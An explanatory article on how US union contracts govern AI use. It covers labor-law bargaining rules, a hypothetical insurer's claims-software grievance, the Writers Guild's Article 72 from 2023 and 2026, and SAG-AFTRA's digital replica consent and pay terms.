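# AI Clauses in Union Contracts as Specifications of Acceptable AI Use

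## How a union contract comes to govern AI

A collective bargaining agreement is a binding contract between an employer, or a group of employers, and a union. It sets pay, hours and other terms of work for everyone in the bargaining unit, the group of jobs the union represents. Since 2023, unions of screenwriters, performers, journalists, health workers and public employees have negotiated AI clauses into these agreements. A notice-and-bargain clause requires the employer to tell the union about a new AI tool and negotiate before using it. A human oversight clause requires a person to review or answer for what an AI system produces or decides. A displacement clause limits the layoffs, lost hours or lost pay that AI causes. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 Economic Policy Institute brief that argues for stronger bargaining law, lists limits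 on surveillance and protections against displacement among the safeguards unions have already won.

Such a clause is a kind of specification, a written statement of what an AI system, or those who deploy it, may, must and must not do. AI developers write specifications for their own models. A union contract differs in that people who work alongside the AI help write it, through their union, and a neutral outsider can order the employer to comply. How this happens depends on labor law, and this account uses the law for private employers in the United States.

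### Who bargains, and about what

Most private employers in the US fall under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. The Act created the National Labor Relations Board (the Board, or NLRB), a federal agency that runs union elections and rules on violations, which the Act calls unfair labor practices. Once a majority of the employees in a unit choose a union, that union bargains for everyone in the unit, including non-members. Government workers bargain under other laws, and independent contractors have no bargaining rights under the Act.

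An invented employer makes the rules easier to follow. Suppose that an insurance company has 300 claims handlers, that one union represents them all, and that the company wants software that reads claims and decides which ones to pay. Under the rules in the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, the company may not go around the union and make a deal with the handlers one by one. It may bargain alone, or through an association of employers if every member agrees to be bound and the union consents. (The Hollywood studios bargain through an association.)

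The Act requires both sides to negotiate in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which are called mandatory subjects. Other lawful subjects are permissive. The Supreme Court distinguished the two in *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Subjects of Bargaining*. Borg-Warner, a manufacturer, refused to sign any contract without two clauses. One required an employee vote on the company's last offer before any strike, and the other made the local branch of the auto workers' union, rather than the national union, the party to the contract. The workers struck in March 1953, and the local gave in that May. The Court accepted that the company had bargained in good faith but held that insisting on the clauses was illegal because neither was about terms of employment. A company may propose a permissive clause, but it may not refuse to sign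 a contract without it. If the other side accepts the clause, it is enforceable.

Justice Harlan, who dissented in part, could not understand how bargaining could allow a party to propose a point but not insist on it. His objection has some force for AI, because much of what a union might want to specify is close to the boundary between what it may insist on and what it may only propose. A rule that the software may not set the handlers' pace of work is plainly about working conditions, but a rule that the insurer must tell customers when software rejected their claims is mostly about customers, so the union could probably propose it but not insist on it.

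Even on a mandatory subject, neither side has to agree to anything. If honest negotiation reaches a deadlock (legally, an "impasse"), the employer may impose terms it has already offered. So a union that relies only on the statute can delay the claims software and perhaps improve the terms on which it is introduced, but cannot veto it.

A signed clause gives a union stronger protection. While the contract is in effect, neither side has to discuss changing the clause, and the employer may not modify it without the union's consent, even in ways employees would welcome. GE Appliances broke the law by raising some employees' contractual pay without the union's consent, according to a February 2026 decision summarized by the NLRB (2026).

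### Decisions, effects and management rights

Employers have no duty to bargain over some business decisions, even when those decisions eliminate jobs. The NLRB describes them as changes in the "scope and direction" of the enterprise, matters at the core of an owner's control. If the insurer stopped selling car insurance, it would have to negotiate the effects on the handlers, such as the order of layoffs, severance pay and transfers, but not the decision itself. Lawyers call this effects bargaining, as distinct from decision bargaining.

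Giving the same work to other people is different. In *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a company should have bargained with the union over its decision to contract out maintenance work. The Court also upheld an order requiring the company to resume its own maintenance operation, reinstate the workers with back pay and negotiate with the union (passage reproduced by Leagle).

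It is less clear whether *Fibreboard* covers replacement by software, and the Board's guidance offers little beyond a warning that the line can be difficult to draw. The handlers' union would argue that the claims still need deciding, so the insurer has changed only who or what does the work. The insurer would answer that the Court pointed to the absence of any capital investment, whereas buying and installing an AI system is a capital investment. The union has a stronger case when a tool changes how people do their jobs rather than whether they have them. In a 1997 case about hidden cameras at a Colgate-Palmolive plant, the Board treated workplace surveillance as a mandatory subject of bargaining. A contract can settle the matter in advance by requiring negotiation over the decision to adopt a tool, whether or not the statute would.

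Employers also use the contract to settle matters in advance. Management rights are the decisions that a contract or the law leaves to the employer alone, and many contracts list them in a separate article. An employer may bargain hard for a long list. In a 1952 case that Harlan's opinion recounts, an insurance company had insisted on sole control of hiring, promotion, discipline and work schedules. The Court refused to forbid this, saying that whether management should hold such powers alone or share them "is an issue for determination across the bargaining table, not by the Board". The same contract may therefore contain an AI clause that limits the employer's decisions and a management-rights article that reserves such decisions to the employer.

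To negotiate about the claims software, the union also has to know what the software does. According to the NLRB, an employer may not refuse to supply relevant information or unreasonably delay supplying it. The union could ask for the software's error rates, or for its records of each handler's speed. This duty has exceptions, and the insurer can hand over only what it has. If the vendor keeps the workings of its model secret, the union has no right to demand them from the vendor. The NLRB's companion guidance for unions, *Collective bargaining*, also requires unions to answer an employer's relevant requests.

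### When a union has given up the right to bargain

Suppose the handlers' contract has a year left and contains nothing about AI. Its management-rights article lets the company "determine the methods, processes and equipment" of its business. The company switches the software on without telling the union. Did the union waive its right to bargain over the change when it accepted that article?

The Board has used two tests, and they would probably give opposite answers here. Under the "clear and unmistakable waiver" test, as quoted in the law firm Proskauer's *NLRB Returns to Exacting Clear and Unmistakable Waiver Standard*, the parties must "unequivocally and specifically express their mutual intention" to let the employer act alone. The word "equipment" is unlikely to express that intention for software that decides claims. Under the "contract coverage" test, the employer may act alone if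 the ordinary meaning of the contract's words puts the change within a power the contract grants, and a claims-reading program is plausibly a process or a piece of equipment.

The waiver test currently applies, though it may not for long. The Board followed it for more than 70 years before switching to contract coverage in *MV Transportation* (2019), then returned to it on December 10, 2024 in *Endurance Environmental Solutions*. The NLRB's announcement, *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard*, justified the return as a way to encourage collective bargaining.

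On August 7, 2026, the Senate confirmed a new Board member, giving Republicans a 3–1 majority. By custom the Board needs three votes to overrule a precedent, as the law firm Taft explains in *A New NLRB Majority*. Taft expects *Endurance* to be overruled, but expects the reversals of recent precedents to come case by case over one to two years. Later that month the Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, who decides which cases to prosecute, also called for overruling *Endurance* and returning to *MV Transportation*. Her memo, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey 2026), told regional offices to apply existing law in the meantime. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* describes the first precedent the enlarged majority reversed, in September, which concerned how far the Act protects employees who lose their temper. By early December 2026 no reversal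 of *Endurance* had come to light.

*Endurance* also protects unions less than it appears to, because employers can appeal. The NLRB's 2019 announcement, *Board Adopts Contract Coverage Standard*, noted that several federal appeals courts had rejected the waiver test, including the court for the District of Columbia, which can review any Board ruling. The 2024 announcement said that most appeals courts apply the test. Both statements can be true, and an employer with a choice of court will prefer one that has rejected the test.

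Carey also intends to challenge two 2023 rulings, *Wendt* and *Tecnocap*, on the ground that they force employers to bargain even over changes of a kind they have long made. Without those rulings, an employer that has always updated its software freely could more easily treat a new AI feature in that software as another update and not bargain over it.

Employers and unions can both respond by changing the contract's wording. Jackson Lewis' *Uphill Battle for Employer Unilateral Changes* tells employers that contracts now need detailed and comprehensive management-rights clauses, which for AI presumably means naming it. A union can ask for a notice-and-bargain clause. If the contract includes one, the Board's choice of test matters much less, because the employer has promised to negotiate and an arbitrator can enforce that promise.

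### A dispute from grievance to court

Suppose the handlers' union wins such a clause in its next contract:

> The company shall give the union 45 days' written notice before using any AI tool that performs or evaluates bargaining-unit work, and shall bargain on request. No such tool shall reject a claim until a claims handler has reviewed the file.

Months later, a customer phones to complain about a rejection letter. The handler named on the letter has never seen the claim. The handler goes to the shop steward, a co-worker who acts for the union, and the union files a written grievance before the contract's deadline. This starts grievance arbitration, the procedure for taking a claimed breach of contract to a neutral arbitrator, whose ruling binds both sides.

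Most grievances never get that far, because the contract first requires a series of meetings with increasingly senior managers. In this grievance, the company replies that the vendor added the feature in a routine update, that a program for sorting claims is not an "AI tool", and that the management-rights article covers equipment in any case. The union asks for the system's logs, which show that no handler had opened the file in nine out of ten rejections.

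The two sides choose an arbitrator, often by taking turns striking names from a list. The hearing resembles an informal trial, with witnesses and documents, and the union has to prove the breach. The contract doesn't define "AI tool", "used" or "reviewed", so the arbitrator must decide what counts as an AI tool, whether the company "used" a feature that its vendor turned on, and whether a handler who could have opened a file but didn't has "reviewed" it. The arbitrator looks at what the negotiators told each other and at how the company has treated other software, and finds for the union on all points.

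As a remedy, the arbitrator orders the company to stop the automatic rejections, to have handlers review the files the software rejected, and to give notice and bargain before using the feature again. Handlers who lost overtime to the software get back pay. The arbitrator's powers come from the contract, so the arbitrator cannot order the vendor to alter its model. Customers have no rights in the case, though some will have their claims paid, but only because the handlers' contract happened to require a review.

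A case like this can easily take most of a year, and the software usually keeps running in the meantime. The handlers typically cannot strike over it, because most contracts that provide for arbitration also forbid strikes during their term.

If the company ignores the ruling, the union can sue in federal court under the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, but the judge will not rehear the dispute. In *Steelworkers v. Enterprise Wheel & Car* (1960), the Supreme Court told judges to enforce an award that "draws its essence" from the contract. In *Paperworkers v. Misco* (1987), it added that judges may not overturn an award even for a serious mistake if the arbitrator was at least arguably interpreting the contract. Courts do refuse to enforce awards that result from fraud, exceed the arbitrator's powers or violate a clear public policy. The insurer's argument for a narrower reading of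 "AI tool" fits none of these exceptions, so the insurer would almost certainly lose. In practice, the arbitrator decides what a vague word in an AI clause means, and the union would have been equally bound if the arbitrator had accepted the insurer's reading.

If the company had refused to hand over the logs, the union could also have filed a charge over that refusal with the Board, which enforces the Act, while the arbitrator enforces the contract. The journalists' union at the news outlet Politico has already taken a dispute over AI tools to arbitration under its contract's AI clause.

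### The method before AI

Unions were bargaining over machines long before AI. Kresge (2020), in *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology*, collected examples going back to the 1940s, including clauses that let a union block a new technology outright. One early contract, which Kresge takes from a 1966 Department of Labor study, set up an "automation fund" run by a committee of union and company representatives and an impartial member. The committee studied the problems that the company's "modernization program" caused and recommended solutions. It trained workers for the new jobs, paid the moving costs of those who transferred to another site, and drew up terms for seniority and transfers. These tasks all dealt with how the new machines affected workers. The committee was not asked to set rules for how the machines should operate, whereas the second sentence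 of the insurer's clause does set such a rule.

### The five parts of a clause

AI clauses vary a good deal in length and ambition, and analyzing each one the same way makes them easier to compare.

| Part | Question | The insurer's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Bound party | Whom does the clause bind? | The insurance company |
| Trigger | What sets off the duty? | Plans to use an AI tool that performs or evaluates unit work; a claim that the tool would reject |
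| Requirement | What must the bound party do or not do? | Give 45 days' notice, bargain on request, reject no claim before a handler's review |
| Proof | What evidence would show a breach? | Not stated; the union had to ask for the logs |
| Remedy | What follows a breach? | Not stated; the arbitrator decided |

The two gaps in the last column have consequences. If the software had kept no logs, the union would have had only the word of one handler and one annoyed customer. Older technology clauses show how negotiators can be more exact. Kresge cites a 2016 contract between Vassar College and the Communications Workers of America that lists what a notice letter must contain, including the nature of the change, its likely effect on jobs and locations, and a timeline. A union can check a letter against this list in minutes. Notice requirements can also be stricter, as when the hotel workers'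 union UNITE HERE obtained 165 days' notice of new technology from Marriott.

An AI clause in a union contract binds the employer that deploys the AI. The model is not a party to the contract, and neither, usually, is the company that developed it, which may not even know the clause exists. The claims handlers' clause can therefore affect the software's behavior only through the insurer's choices about which product to buy, which features to turn on, and whether to require the vendor to build in a review step and keep logs. If an employer builds its own AI tools, a clause can govern their design directly.

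## The Hollywood writers' contracts of 2023 and 2026

Hollywood's screenwriters belong to two unions, the Writers Guild of America West and the Writers Guild of America East, which bargain together (here "the Guild", or WGA). The studios bargain through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). Every few years the two sides renew the Minimum Basic Agreement, which sets minimum pay for each kind of script and the rules for writing credits. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a few months before the 2023 talks, and the resulting contract has an article on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video.

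### From a proposed ban to Article 72

The Guild's *Status as of May 1, 2023* lists three demands on AI. The Guild demanded that AI not write or rewrite "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, treatments and the other writing it covers. It also demanded that AI output not serve as source material, as a novel does for a film, and that nobody use writing covered by the contract to train AI. The studios rejected all three demands and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

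The writers began a 148-day strike the next day. AI was only one of the issues, alongside staffing and streaming pay. The Guild estimated that its proposals together were worth $429 million a year to writers and that the studios' offer was worth $86 million. Still, Coyle (2023), reporting for the Associated Press, called the strike one of the first major labor battles over generative AI in the workplace.

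On August 11, about 100 days into the strike, the studios made an offer that already contained most of the eventual AI article. According to the AMPTP's August 2023 press release, they now accepted that AI is not a writer, that an AI-generated draft should not reduce a writer's pay or credit, that studios should disclose such drafts, and that no studio could make a writer use AI to write. The AMPTP pointed out that writers had less protection against some human competitors. A Guild member hired to revise a script bought from a British writer working outside the agreement would have a lower minimum pay than one revising an AI draft. The release did not mention AI training.

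LRI Online's *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), from a labor-relations consultancy, argues that the result "isn't necessarily a union win" and protects studios as much as writers. The first claim is hard to accept, because the studios offered only meetings in May and nearly the whole article after three months of picketing. The second is more plausible. Studios make their money from copyrights, and a script written by a machine may not qualify for one, so they had their own reasons to want a human author on every project.

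The final deal, which the Guild valued at $233 million a year (WGA, *Tentative Agreement*, September 2023), replaced the proposed ban on AI writing with a definition of literary material that excludes AI-generated text. Studios may still generate as much text as they like. The deal also replaced the proposed ban on training with a statement that both sides kept whatever rights they had.

### Article 72, clause by clause

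The full wording is in the WGA's 2023 memorandum of agreement, which records the changes the parties negotiated to their earlier contract. Article 72 has seven paragraphs, A to G.

Paragraph A defines generative AI as AI that "learns patterns from data and produces content", with ChatGPT, Llama, MidJourney and Dall-E as examples. It excludes "traditional AI", such as visual-effects software and programs that perform "operational and analytical functions". Language models are hard to classify under this definition because they do much of their analysis by producing text. If a studio uses a model to summarize and grade scripts from literary agents, an arbitrator could reasonably classify the model as either generative or traditional AI.

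**AI is not a writer.** Under paragraph B, neither kind of AI is a "writer", because neither is a person, and nothing that either produces is literary material. Pay scales, credits and residuals (payments when a studio reuses a work) all depend on who wrote the literary material, so the rule excludes AI from all three. It applies to earlier contracts too. However, nothing in Article 72 stops a studio from generating a script and filming it without hiring a writer. The Guild's May proposal was meant to prevent that.

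**Drafts that a studio hands over.** Paragraph C applies when a studio gives a writer unpublished AI-generated text and tells the writer to base a script on it. The studio must disclose that AI produced the text. It must then ignore the text when it works out what the writer is due:

- The text is not "assigned material". Writers who start from assigned material, such as an existing draft, have lower minimums.
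- It is not "source material", which would affect the writer's credit.
- It cannot cost the writer "separated rights". These are rights that the writer of an original script can keep although the studio owns the copyright, such as payment for sequels.

The disclosure duty is narrower than the Guild's description of it. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page for members, says that a company must disclose whether any material it gives writers was generated by AI or incorporates AI-generated material. Under the contract, the duty applies only when the company instructs the writer to use the text as a basis for writing. An executive who sends AI-written notes on a draft, or an AI-written outline with the message "just for inspiration", could argue that paragraph C does not apply. The Guild would reply that writers understand such a message as an instruction to use the material, and it might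 win, but it would have to bring the case.

Paragraph C also doesn't cover published text, so a studio could evade it by putting an AI-generated novella online and then hiring a writer to adapt it. The companies therefore promised not to publish AI text "for the purposes of evading this provision". To enforce that promise, the Guild would need to prove that a company published the text for that purpose. The promise also doesn't cover an AI-written novel that someone else published and a studio bought in good faith.

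When a writer uses AI with the company's consent, paragraph C makes the result literary material and the writer its author, however much of the text the model generated. But the article never defines "produced", so it is unclear what happens when a studio executive prompts a model, rewrites half of the output and hands over the result as a human draft.

Paragraph D requires writers to get the company's consent, which it may refuse, before using AI, and to follow the company's AI policies, including those on privacy and copyright. This is the part of the article that most clearly binds the writers rather than the company. It does not specify how to classify a script whose writer used AI secretly.

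Paragraph E bars the companies from requiring a writer, "as a condition of employment", to use a program that generates what would be literary material if a person had written it. They may still require other programs, such as a plagiarism checker. One writer told LAist that the permission to use AI was "us being open to the future", but added that every writer he knew loathed the technology. Paragraph E would be hard to apply to indirect pressure. If a studio gives writers half the usual time, some may feel they have no choice but to use ChatGPT, even though the studio has not required it.

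**Training.** Article 72 neither permits nor forbids training AI on writers' work. In paragraph F, both sides describe the law on generative AI as uncertain and reserve their rights. For example, writers who have kept certain rights in their television work, or the Guild on their behalf, may still argue that those rights cover training AI on it. Ownership is probably the main reason the article leaves the question open. August, a screenwriter speaking for the Guild just after the strike, explained that film and television scripts are works made for hire, so the studios hold the copyright. The Guild was asking the studios to give up a use of their own property before anyone knew its price. August concluded that writers needed public policy as well as a contract.

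Paragraph G of Article 72 entitles the Guild to meet each company at least twice a year, under confidentiality agreements, to review how the company uses and intends to use generative AI. The Guild also keeps its statutory right to request information it needs to enforce the article. The article provides no other way to discover a breach and does not require companies to keep records of what their employees generate.

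### What a studio pays for rewriting an AI draft

The negotiators included two worked examples in paragraph C but gave no dollar amounts. AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026) lists rates for May 2026 to May 2027 that can be used to price the first example.

Suppose a studio is planning a film with a budget of at least $5 million, the contract's threshold for "high budget". It has a model generate a complete screenplay, not based on any novel, treatment or earlier script, and hires a writer, Writer A, to rewrite it. The studio has to tell Writer A where the draft came from. The contract treats Writer A as having started from scratch, so the studio also has to pay at least the minimum for a screenplay, $103,822, plus the supplement for a screenplay with no assigned material, $23,077. The total is $126,899, the same amount that WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) lists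 for an original screenplay without a treatment.

If a person had written the same draft under the contract, Writer A's minimum would have been $46,152, the rate for a rewrite. Since 2026, a higher rate has also existed for a "page-one rewrite", in which the studio directs the writer to replace all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. That rate applies only if the writer's own contract uses the term.

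| Minimum pay, May 2026 to May 2027 | High budget | Low budget |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rewriting an AI draft under Article 72 | $126,899 | $61,990 |
| Page-one rewrite of a human draft | $57,500 | $31,500 |
| Ordinary rewrite of a human draft | $46,152 | $30,273 |

On the high-budget film, Article 72 makes Writer A's minimum pay $80,747 higher than it would be for an ordinary rewrite. The difference was $74,626 when the clause took effect in September 2023, based on the older rates in WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2025), and it will reach $88,233 in the last year of the current contract. A writer who already earns $500,000 for a rewrite gets no automatic raise from the article, because that fee exceeds both minimums.

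The AI draft also does not affect Writer A's credit. Because the draft is not source material, Writer A does not have to share authorship with it and remains eligible for separated rights. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), an article on a Harvard Law School journal site, notes that a reduced credit would also have reduced residuals, so this part of the rule could eventually be worth more than the fee.

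The studio then hires Writer B to revise Writer A's script. Writer B gets the ordinary rewrite minimum of $46,152, and the Guild considers Writer A's script when it determines Writer B's credit. Writer A counts as the first author, and the model is not treated as an author.

In the second example, a studio gives a writer an AI-generated story and asks for a teleplay (a television script). For a one-hour network program in prime time, the studio must pay the writer at least $47,460, the minimum for story and teleplay together, instead of $31,225, the minimum for a teleplay alone.

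Neither example covers the right to a second paid draft. A studio that hires a writer for a first-draft screenplay must also hire that writer for a rewrite, unless the fee is high enough. The 2026 contract raised that cutoff from 200 to 225 percent of the minimum. Someone who rewrites an AI draft has a good argument for this right, because the Guild considers such a person "the first writer of the screenplay", but the contract's text doesn't settle the question.

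Article 72 protects the pay of whoever gets the job, but a studio can still save money by generating a draft and hiring fewer writers. If the studio would otherwise have hired one writer for an original script, the AI draft saves nothing in minimum pay, because the studio owes $126,899 either way. But films often go through several writers. Hiring one to write the script and another to revise it costs at least $173,051. If the model's draft is good enough to replace the first writer's, the studio saves $46,152.

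The rule also gives a dishonest studio a reason to hide where a draft came from, which could save it up to $80,747. Proving that a model wrote the draft would be much harder than remedying the violation, which would be fairly simple by the standards of AI clauses. If the Guild found out, an arbitrator could order the studio to pay the shortfall, plus the contract's late-payment interest of 1.5 percent a month.

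### The 2026 duty to report training licenses

The Guild and the studios reached their next agreement on April 4, 2026, four weeks before the old one ran out and without a strike. It left paragraphs A to F of Article 72 as they were. Its one change on AI, Item 15 of WGA's 2026 memorandum of agreement, added a duty to paragraph G. (The screen performers' 2026 contract has a matching clause.)

A company must now notify the Guild in writing if it licenses literary material for AI training, but only if the license meets every one of several conditions. The licensee must be a "non-affiliated third party". The license must provide for payment to the company. The system must be a generative one that is "public-facing" and commercially available, and the purpose of the training must be to create new outputs. A deal in which a studio sold an AI company the right to train a public chatbot on its scripts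 would qualify. Many other uses of the same scripts would not:

- A studio trains its own model on its own scripts.
- A studio passes scripts to a company under the same ownership. Amazon, for instance, owns a studio and also develops AI models.
- A studio licenses scripts for free. A swap of scripts for software or computing time might count as payment, or might not.
- A vendor trains a private tool that only the studio's staff can use.
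- A developer trains a system to sort scripts, predict audiences or detect copying rather than to create anything new.
- Someone feeds a script to a finished model as part of a prompt, which is not training.
- A developer copies scripts from the internet without a license.

The last of these angers writers most, and no contract between the Guild and the studios could have covered it directly, because the developer isn't a party. The studios completely control the first two, and a notice requirement would have made them give up little beyond some secrecy.

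The Guild and the studios are likely to dispute whether the duty covers finished films and episodes. WGA's summary of the 2026 contract says it covers scripts "or the produced projects based on those scripts", but the clause itself mentions only literary material. The summary warns members that the memorandum's wording controls where the two differ. A developer of video models would probably want the footage and might never ask for the script. The Guild could argue that anyone who trains on an episode also trains on its dialogue and plot, which are the writer's work. A studio could answer that the negotiators knew how to write "motion pictures" and didn't.

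After receiving notice, the Guild may ask for a meeting, and the company must discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any". The company does not have to pay writers or even make an offer. The clause sets no deadline for the notice. The duty to give notice arises when the company "grants" a license, so the Guild may learn of a deal after the company has signed it. Unlike the clause at Vassar College, this one does not specify what the notice must contain.

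The clause is still of some use. Until 2026, a studio could have sold its whole library for training without telling the Guild, unless the subject came up in a twice-yearly meeting or the Guild asked about it. Now a studio that signs a qualifying license without telling the Guild breaches the contract, and the Guild could presumably take the breach to arbitration. The negotiators expressly exempted another new provision in the same memorandum from arbitration, which suggests that they would have exempted this one if they had meant to. If studios report several lucrative licenses before the contract expires on May 1, 2030, the Guild will know in the next negotiation that there is money to ask for.

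### Ratification and enforcement

Members ratified the 2026 contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.4 percent in favor, according to the WGA's announcement of April 24, 2026. AI was a small part of the package they voted on. The Guild's main aim had been to rescue its health fund, for which it won a projected $280 million in new company contributions. The announcement listed those contributions, pay increases, streaming residuals and the page-one rewrite among the gains, and mentioned AI only as a trend to monitor. The vote therefore shows that members preferred the whole package to a fight, but it doesn't show whether they liked Item 15.

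There is little public evidence on how Article 72 has worked in practice. In 2025 Written By, the Guild's magazine, reported that the Guild had met with each major studio individually and found no evidence that any of them was generating written material with AI or assigning writers to work on it. The pay rule may have removed the incentive, the AI drafts of the time may not have been worth rewriting, or the studios may have been wary about copyright. The Guild may also have missed some cases, since it depended on what the companies chose to tell it and on reports from members. The 2025 finding is a poor guide to late 2026 because the models have improved so much since then.

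The Guild's page on AI, updated on November 13, 2026, describes no arbitration under Article 72. There may have been some, because grievances often stay private. The Guild asks members to report any AI they encounter at work and has set up a committee of writers to collect such experiences.

The Guild has already challenged the use of AI to transcribe pitch meetings, in which writers describe ideas aloud in the hope of being hired, and it tells writers to refuse. It bases its objection on its older campaign against unpaid work rather than on Article 72, arguing that a transcript of the idea gives the studio written material it hasn't paid for. An AI clause doesn't have to anticipate every use of AI if the rest of the contract already protects the interests that a new use would threaten.

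The Guild has addressed AI training mostly outside the contract. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, urging them to stop AI developers from taking writers' work. It had to ask the studios because they hold the copyrights and are usually the ones who can sue. The Guild has also supported bills in Congress and California that would make developers disclose what they train on. It has joined briefs in copyright cases, most recently two in October 2026 supporting *The New York Times* against Microsoft and OpenAI.

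### Authorship without a ban

The case for the deal is that it identified what writers stood to lose and protected it without trying to keep AI out of the industry. *What the WGA contract tells us about workers navigating AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, finds four values in the terms: authority over when a project uses AI, agency in how a writer works with it, disclosure, and consent to training. The first three describe paragraphs C to E fairly well. Studios can follow these rules without an expert, and the rules don't depend on how any particular model works, which has helped them last through three years of rapid change.

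On consent to AI training, paragraph F only preserves a legal argument that writers may lose. It does not let them negotiate terms for training on their material, although Tech Policy Press describes it that way. Even after the 2026 contract, a writer whose scripts a studio has licensed to an AI company can neither refuse that use nor insist on a share of the money.

The other large gap is employment. *Written By* recalls that writers went into the 2023 talks worried about studios "piling more work onto fewer writers", but Article 72 has no displacement clause. The same contract does set minimum staffs for television. A series with a writers' room needs at least three writers for a season of up to six episodes, five for seven to twelve, and six for longer seasons. The Guild had asked for as many as twelve. These minimums apply whatever software the room uses, so they limit displacement by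 AI without mentioning it. They don't apply when one writer writes the whole season, which was very hard in 2023 and is presumably easier with a good model. Feature films have no minimum staff.

Some critics on the left reject the whole approach. World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) calls the writers' and performers' 2026 contracts "a coordinated betrayal by union bureaucracies". "Betrayal" is hard to reconcile with a 90 percent vote, but the Guild did win little on AI in 2026. Its bargaining position was weak because work had become scarcer, which the Guild attributed to a contraction of the industry, and the health fund was running short of money. In a strike over training licenses, members would have given up income and perhaps health coverage for a share of revenue that might not exist. Settling was probably the right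 decision, but the four-year term means that until 2030 the Guild cannot reopen Article 72 without the studios' agreement, and the article still uses a 2023 definition of generative AI.

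## The screen performers' contracts of 2023 and 2026

Film and television actors shared the writers' worry that AI would take their work, and they also worried because studios can now copy them. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in 2023, partly over AI, and settled with the same studio association, the AMPTP. The contract covers films and scripted programs for television and streaming. It treats an AI-made figure differently depending on whether viewers can recognize a real performer in it. If they can, the figure is a digital replica, a computer-made copy of that performer's voice or likeness, and the performer generally has to consent to its use. If the figure looks like a real performer but not like any particular one, it is a synthetic (a "synthetic performer" before 2026), and the studio has to negotiate with the union.

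### Consent and pay under the 2023 contract

SAG-AFTRA's memorandum of agreement, *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), contains the full rules. They treat making a replica and using it as separate acts.

Suppose a low-budget film hires an actor for one day to play a bank guard, and the director wants a replica of the guard for later scenes. The contract calls this an "employment-based" replica because the actor has a job on the film. The producer must give notice 48 hours before the scan, or at hiring if the actor is hired later than that. Consent must be "clear and conspicuous", and the actor must sign or initial it separately. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas*, a bulletin for members, explains that a producer therefore cannot order an actor who is already on set to be scanned, or rely on fine print for consent. Scanning on a working day counts as work time. For a scan on another day,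 the actor usually gets a day's pay, or half a day's pay for up to four hours if the producer chose the date to suit the actor.

To put the replica into new scenes, the producer needs consent to a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". The contract doesn't define the phrase. "For use in the film as required" is probably too vague, while "the guard falls from the roof in the final scene" is probably specific enough. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, a producer who changes the planned use has to ask for consent again.

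The producer also pays for the days of acting that the replica replaces. It must estimate in good faith, using objective criteria, how many days the actor would have needed to perform the scenes in person, and pay the actor's daily rate for each. SAGindie's *NOTICE* (2026), written for independent filmmakers, lists a low-budget minimum of $834 a day from July 2026. At that rate, three days of the guard's replica cost $2,502, the same as hiring the guard for three days, though the producer may still save on crew, sets and travel. The payment counts as wages, and the actor also earns residuals if the same performance in person would have earned them.

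There are several exceptions:

- The producer needs no consent if the new material "remains substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded".
- The rules on use do not cover stunts that would seriously endanger a person, or scenes in which nobody could recognize the actor, such as those with a masked character.
- The producer owes nothing extra if the actor's existing pay would have covered the work. In the contract's own example, an actor with a major role in an hour-long program works for three days, the replica does the equivalent of three more, and the actor gets no additional pay.
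- The producer owes nothing extra for using the replica in a scene that the actor also performed, for instance to move the actor from the front seat of a car to the back.
- The producer owes nothing extra to "Schedule F" performers, who have large guaranteed fees. For feature films, the 2023 contract raised the threshold from $65,000 to $80,000.

The third exception lets producers use replicas to reduce the number of days an actor works. The consent requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because the producer may ask for consent in the employment contract, and an actor who refuses may lose the part. The writers' agreement bars studios from making the use of AI a condition of a writer's employment, but the replica terms don't bar producers from making consent a condition of an actor's.

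Actors have more control over reuse in a different film, series or medium. The producer must get written consent at the time of the new use, when the actor no longer needs the original job. The producer must also bargain separately over pay, and the day rate is usually the minimum. An actor can consent at hiring only to named projects in a planned set, such as a trilogy, and only with a description of the use in each. The actor must also have a job on the later film, or have died before it began production. The producer needs consent from Schedule F performers too, but the contract does not entitle them to more money for the reuse.

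**Replicas made independently.** A studio can also build a replica of a performer it has not hired, or license one that the performer already owns. If the replica plays a character and viewers would recognize the performer, the studio must get the performer's signed consent to a reasonably specific description of the use. The 2023 contract set no minimum price, but the studio had to make pension and health contributions on whatever it paid. The studio does not need consent if the First Amendment protects the use, as it may for satire, docudrama or biography.

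Consent to any of these uses remains valid after the performer's death unless the performer limited it. If the performer died without consenting, the studio must ask whoever controls the performer's rights, or the union if the studio can't identify or find that person.

**Digital alteration.** Similar rules apply when a studio changes a recorded performance. The studio needs the performer's consent to a reasonably specific description of the change, unless the result stays substantially as scripted, performed or recorded. The contract sets no fee for alteration. It also exempts many kinds of post-production work, including changes to make-up, timing, pitch and tone, an "adjustment in dialogue or narration", and "other similar purposes". For example, a studio may rewrite lines about a plane crash before selling the film to airlines. Read broadly, the dialogue exemption could cover changes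 that matter a great deal to an actor. In *SAG-AFTRA Strike 2023 Summary of Agreed Terms*, a summary for production staff, Carter expected later negotiation and probably litigation to settle the scope of this exemption and those for scripted material and foreign languages.

Background actors have similar consent rules, and a displacement clause bars producers from using their replicas instead of hiring the number of background actors that the contract covers for a scene. In 2023 the union also raised that number on the West Coast to match the East. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) projected that this would add 10,700 days of covered work a year. If a producer uses a background actor's replica in a speaking part, it must pay the principal performer's rate, which on a low-budget film is $834 a day instead of $231.

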